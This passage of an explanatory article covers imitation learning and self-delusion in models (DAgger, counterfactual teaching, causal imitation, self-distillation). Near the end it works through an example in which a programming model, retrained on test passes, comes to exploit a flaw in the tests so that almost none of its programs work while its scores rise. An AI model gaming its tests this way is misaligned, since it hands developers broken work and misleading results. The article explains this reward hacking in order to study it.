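The general proof uses the same argument. The model's actions depend only on its inputs, so their probabilities cancel, as the coin's probability did in the box game. A sufficiently flexible model therefore learns P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ), which is the Bayesian control rule, without calculating it explicitly.

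For the cheeseburger conversation, the method would need a trainer who has the menu. After each of the model's answers, right or wrong, the trainer would write what a waiter should say next. If the menu changed from one training conversation to the next, the model's earlier "cheeseburgers" would not help it predict the trainer's reply, so the model would learn to ignore its own guesses. This would take a lot of work, because the trainer has to respond to whatever the model writes.

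### How DAgger differs

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes DAgger as a series of rounds in which an expert and a learner share control. The expert's share shrinks towards zero over time. In every situation that comes up, the expert states what it would do, and the learner trains on the expert's answers from all rounds so far.

The inventors of DAgger wanted to reduce covariate shift and did not consider hidden variables. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger's advantage over behaviour cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but the need for counterfactual teaching does not shrink. The two methods are still closely related. According to *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, counterfactual teaching is equivalent to Forward, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, if the learner trains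 with log loss.

DAgger can therefore remove self-delusion too, if the expert knows the hidden variable and the learner receives the history. But the data from its early rounds include some of the expert's own actions, which do carry information about the hidden variable. Suppose the expert makes the first pull in half of the slot-machine games, the learner makes it at random in the other half, and nothing in the data shows who pulled. After a loss on arm 1, the expert then recommends arm 1 again in 19% of cases, more than the correct 14% but less than the 27% in the recordings. This bias fades as the learner makes more of the pulls.

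Li and colleagues used DAgger to train programming agents, with a larger model as the expert. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems, their agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8%. That was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with on-policy distillation, the best of the other methods they tried. The larger model saw only the agent's context, so the result is evidence about unfamiliar situations, not about hidden facts.

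In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student model begins a task, and the expert model takes over at a random point and finishes it. The expert receives no sign that another model wrote the first part. If the expert tends to treat its own earlier text as correct, it will also treat the student's mistakes as correct, and the student may learn to do the same from the expert's example.

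### Why recordings are not enough

Suppose we try counterfactual teaching with only recordings of the game with the prize and the frog. We take a recording that reads "box 1, prize" and let the model choose first. If the model chooses box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Any other recording that begins with "box 2" will show a prize, because it comes from a game in which the prize was in box 2. In the game we started with, the model would have found a frog.

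Even recordings of every possible sequence would not help, because the right continuation depends on where the prize was. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem and concluded that a solution would need assumptions about what the hidden variable could be.

The Bayesian control rule relies on one such assumption, a list of possible worlds with a known expert for each. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers another kind of assumption, about which variables influence which. If the causal graph meets certain conditions, ordinary behaviour cloning can match the expert even without some of what the expert saw.

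*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* gives an example in which airline experts set a profit margin, but the recorded price also depends on operating costs they did not know. A model that copies the prices learns the cost fluctuations as if the experts had intended them. The paper's method assumes that this noise is added to the expert's action and that noise from more than k steps ago is unrelated to the noise now.

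Under these assumptions, the older part of the history is an instrument, meaning a variable that helps predict the current situation but is unrelated to the current noise. One network learns to predict the next k steps from the older history. A second network then learns a policy whose actions match the recorded ones on average, given that older history, so the noise averages out.

The researchers tested the method on simulated ticket pricing and three simulated bodies, with 40 recordings of 500 steps each. It beat behaviour cloning and the other methods in all four tasks, but its advantage shrank as k rose from 1 to 20. At k = 20, it priced tickets about as well as a method that ignored the experts' private knowledge. The user also has to supply k and generally cannot confirm it from the data. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) instead uses statistical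 tests to look for valid instruments in the data.

However, self-delusion remains after the noise is removed. The policy in the airline example still infers the experts' private knowledge from the whole history, including past actions, as if the experts had chosen those actions. When the policy is in use, it has chosen them itself. The slot-machine recordings contain none of this noise, and a model trained on them still learns 27% instead of 14%.

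### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no expert while the model plays. They used the lock with 15 switches, five of which only the expert knows how to set. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. In the recordings, the lock always opened once the expert had set the last five switches, so the network predicted the same result when it flipped them itself.

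Douglas and colleagues then let the network play, marked each of its games as a success or a failure, and trained it further on these games. They also trained a separate network from scratch on random play, for as many steps in total:

| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert recordings, then the network's own labelled games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
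| Random play only | not measured | 0.05% |

The delusion measure is the relative entropy between the network's predictions of whether the lock will open and the true probabilities. A model that is certain of an event with a true probability of 25% would score 1.386, and one that gives it a probability of 53% would score about 0.18. The further training therefore removed most, but not all, of the false confidence.

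The network hardly got better at opening the lock. The percentages correspond to 1,667 and 1,746 successes in 10,240 games, a difference that could be due to chance. The network had learned to treat the code as unknown, but this did not reveal the code. A player who expects the first combination to fail can use the remaining moves to try others. Douglas and colleagues mention this advantage, but it made little difference here.

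The last row of the table shows why the recordings were still useful. The network used them to learn the rules and the ten fixed switches, which random play almost never revealed. Correcting the network's false confidence afterwards took comparatively little training.

Douglas and colleagues also prove that this kind of retraining removes the delusion in general. When the model acts without seeing the hidden variable, its actions are independent of that variable, so the new data show what those actions cause. The proof requires a new random value of the hidden variable for each game. If every training game used the same code, the network would learn that code and become confident again, but it would be wrong once the code changed. A language model that trains repeatedly on the same questions can likewise learn the answers without learning how unreliable its guesses are on new questions.

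### Training language models on their own text

Two common ways of training language models also use the model's own output. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks them. Training then makes the better answers more likely. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model assesses every token the student writes. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this is also a form of reinforcement learning, in which the reward is high for text that the teacher finds likely. Li and colleagues compare such methods by who produces the context and what the model learns from:

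| Method | Who produces the context | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher | The teacher's next action |
| DAgger | Teacher and student | The teacher's next action |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probability for each token the student wrote |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | A score for the whole answer |

The last three all reduce exposure bias, because the model trains on contexts that it helped produce, but not all of them remove self-delusion. In ordinary distillation, the teacher receives the same context as the student. If the student guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper, a teacher that can't identify the author may also treat "Maxwell" as evidence of who wrote it, and the student then learns to do the same.

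Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem if the checker has the real author's name, but the result depends on how it scores the answers. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of guessing the author. If a right answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, a guess averages 0.1 points, so training favours guessing over "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, a guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, so training favours "I don't know", which still scores 0. Training the padlock network on predictions of the result corrected its confidence directly, which a reward for right answers alone does not do.

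### Inserted errors and the model's own

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to teach self-correction that take less. One idea comes from self-driving cars, where engineers trained a network on camera images that they had artificially shifted to one side, and the network learned to steer back to the middle of the lane.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried the same with three small language models on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They inserted one to four wrong steps into a fifth of the worked examples and followed each with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correction, but not the wrong step.

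The models learned to recognise inserted errors but not the errors that the same models made after training on clean examples. Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the inserted errors and 8% of the natural ones on Sudoku, and Gemma 3 recognised 83% and 20% on multiplication. The training improved final accuracy by less than 5% on multiplication. On Sudoku, it improved accuracy by about 10% for two of the models and not at all for the third.

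In multiplication, the inserted errors covered nearly all the errors the model makes naturally. Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 artificial errors for each of 100 natural ones, and between 95% and 99% of the natural errors appeared among them exactly. The difference is that a natural error occurs where the model's own calculation favors the wrong digit, so repeating the calculation tends to give the same wrong result. When a program inserts a random wrong digit, the model's calculation usually gives a different digit.

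Recognising an error was not always enough to correct it either. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of its natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct one, it often flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. This explains why the method works better for cars. A car's sensors show that it is too far to the left however it got there, while a wrong sum looks right to the model that produced it.

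Wu and colleagues conclude that a model has to practise on its own errors, which would explain why reinforcement learning succeeds. Their experiment shows that one alternative fails, but they did not train the same models with reinforcement learning, so it does not show that reinforcement learning would succeed on these tasks.

### A teacher who knows the answer

On-policy self-distillation is the closest large-scale counterpart to counterfactual teaching. The teacher is a copy of the student that also receives the solution to the problem. It predicts each next token from what the student has written so far, and the student learns to match these predictions. Results so far are mixed.

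Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that a model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times per answer when it wasn't given the solution, and about 9 times when it was. Fine-tuning the model on 800 correct answers written with the solution lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning it on 800 correct answers written without the solution lowered the score only to 51.0%.

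The same happened when the student wrote its own text and the informed teacher assessed it. The student's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while reinforcement learning raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of expressed doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) supports this explanation with a more direct test. A 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score fell from 80.0% to 43.3% after it was trained on its own correct answers, written without expressions of doubt. Models trained this way also corrected themselves less often.

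This also shows a limit of counterfactual teaching. An expert who knows the best arm never needs to test the others, and a teacher who has the solution never needs to check its work. The student can learn how often informed experts choose each action, but it sees no examples of how to find out what the experts already know.

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested whether giving the teacher the solution helps it to teach. The solution did help teachers solve problems. When teachers of three sizes continued work that contained an error, they reached a valid solution in 75% to 89% of attempts with the supplied solution and 49% to 66% without it. But even with it, they recognised only 13% to 26% of the faulty passages as faulty. They could have recovered by following the supplied solution without noticing the student's error.

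Showing the teacher the solution helped the students little. The largest improvements came when the teacher used its thinking mode and the student did not. In that setup, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 15.2 percentage points higher, and the 8-billion-parameter student 8.6 points higher, when the teacher had seen only the problem than when it had also seen the solution. Training mostly made the students more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. When Qiu and Agarwal trained students directly on verified corrections, none of the versions got better at recovering from errors.

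A teacher may train a student better when it is given less information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, describes a method that shows the teacher only the first half of the solution, without the answer, so that the student has a more realistic example to follow.

### When does a model's own output correct it?

Ortega and colleagues warn that a model retrained on its own text will only confirm its delusions. Douglas and colleagues, however, removed a delusion by training a network on games it had played. Both are right, because a model generating text also makes up the results of the actions it describes, while the results in the games came from outside the network.

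Suppose the model in the box game writes 1,000 records by itself, including what is in the box. It predicts a prize whatever it chooses, so all 1,000 records show a prize, and training on them changes nothing. If the model makes the same choices but someone opens a real box each time, about 500 records show a prize and 500 a frog. After training on these, the model gives a prize a probability of one half, which is correct.

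The real results also have to make up a large enough share of the data. If we mix 1,000 of these real games with 1,000 of the expert's records and don't mark which is which, 75% of the records show a prize. The model then remains too confident when it plays and becomes too cautious when it predicts the expert. Training only on the model's own games, as in the padlock experiment, avoids this, and so would reliably labeling who made each choice.

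For a language model, a user or another program might supply the result, but the source must be independent of the model. If the grader accepts every prize the model reports, all the records will again show a prize. A grader makes the same mistake by checking an answer about Maxwell against a web page the model wrote.

A wrong reward can do more damage than no reward. Douglas and colleagues did not test a wrong reward, but their proof about retraining on successes shows that the model would converge to whatever the grader approves most often. This is because the odds shift in each round according to a ratio of success rates, which depends only on what the grader counts as a success.

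Random grading errors do little harm. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. If the grader reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, it approves the first action 82% of the time and the second 74%, so training still comes to favor the first action, but slightly more slowly.

Errors that favour a particular action are much worse. Suppose a programming model's honest solutions work and pass the tests 80% of the time. Programs that exploit a flaw in the tests pass 90% of the time but never work. At first, only 1% of the model's programs exploit the flaw:

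| Rounds of retraining | Programs that exploit the flaw | Pass the tests | Really work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 80% | 79% |
| 10 | 3% | 80% | 77% |
| 50 | 78% | 88% | 17% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.1% |

A developer who looked only at the test results would see steady improvement.
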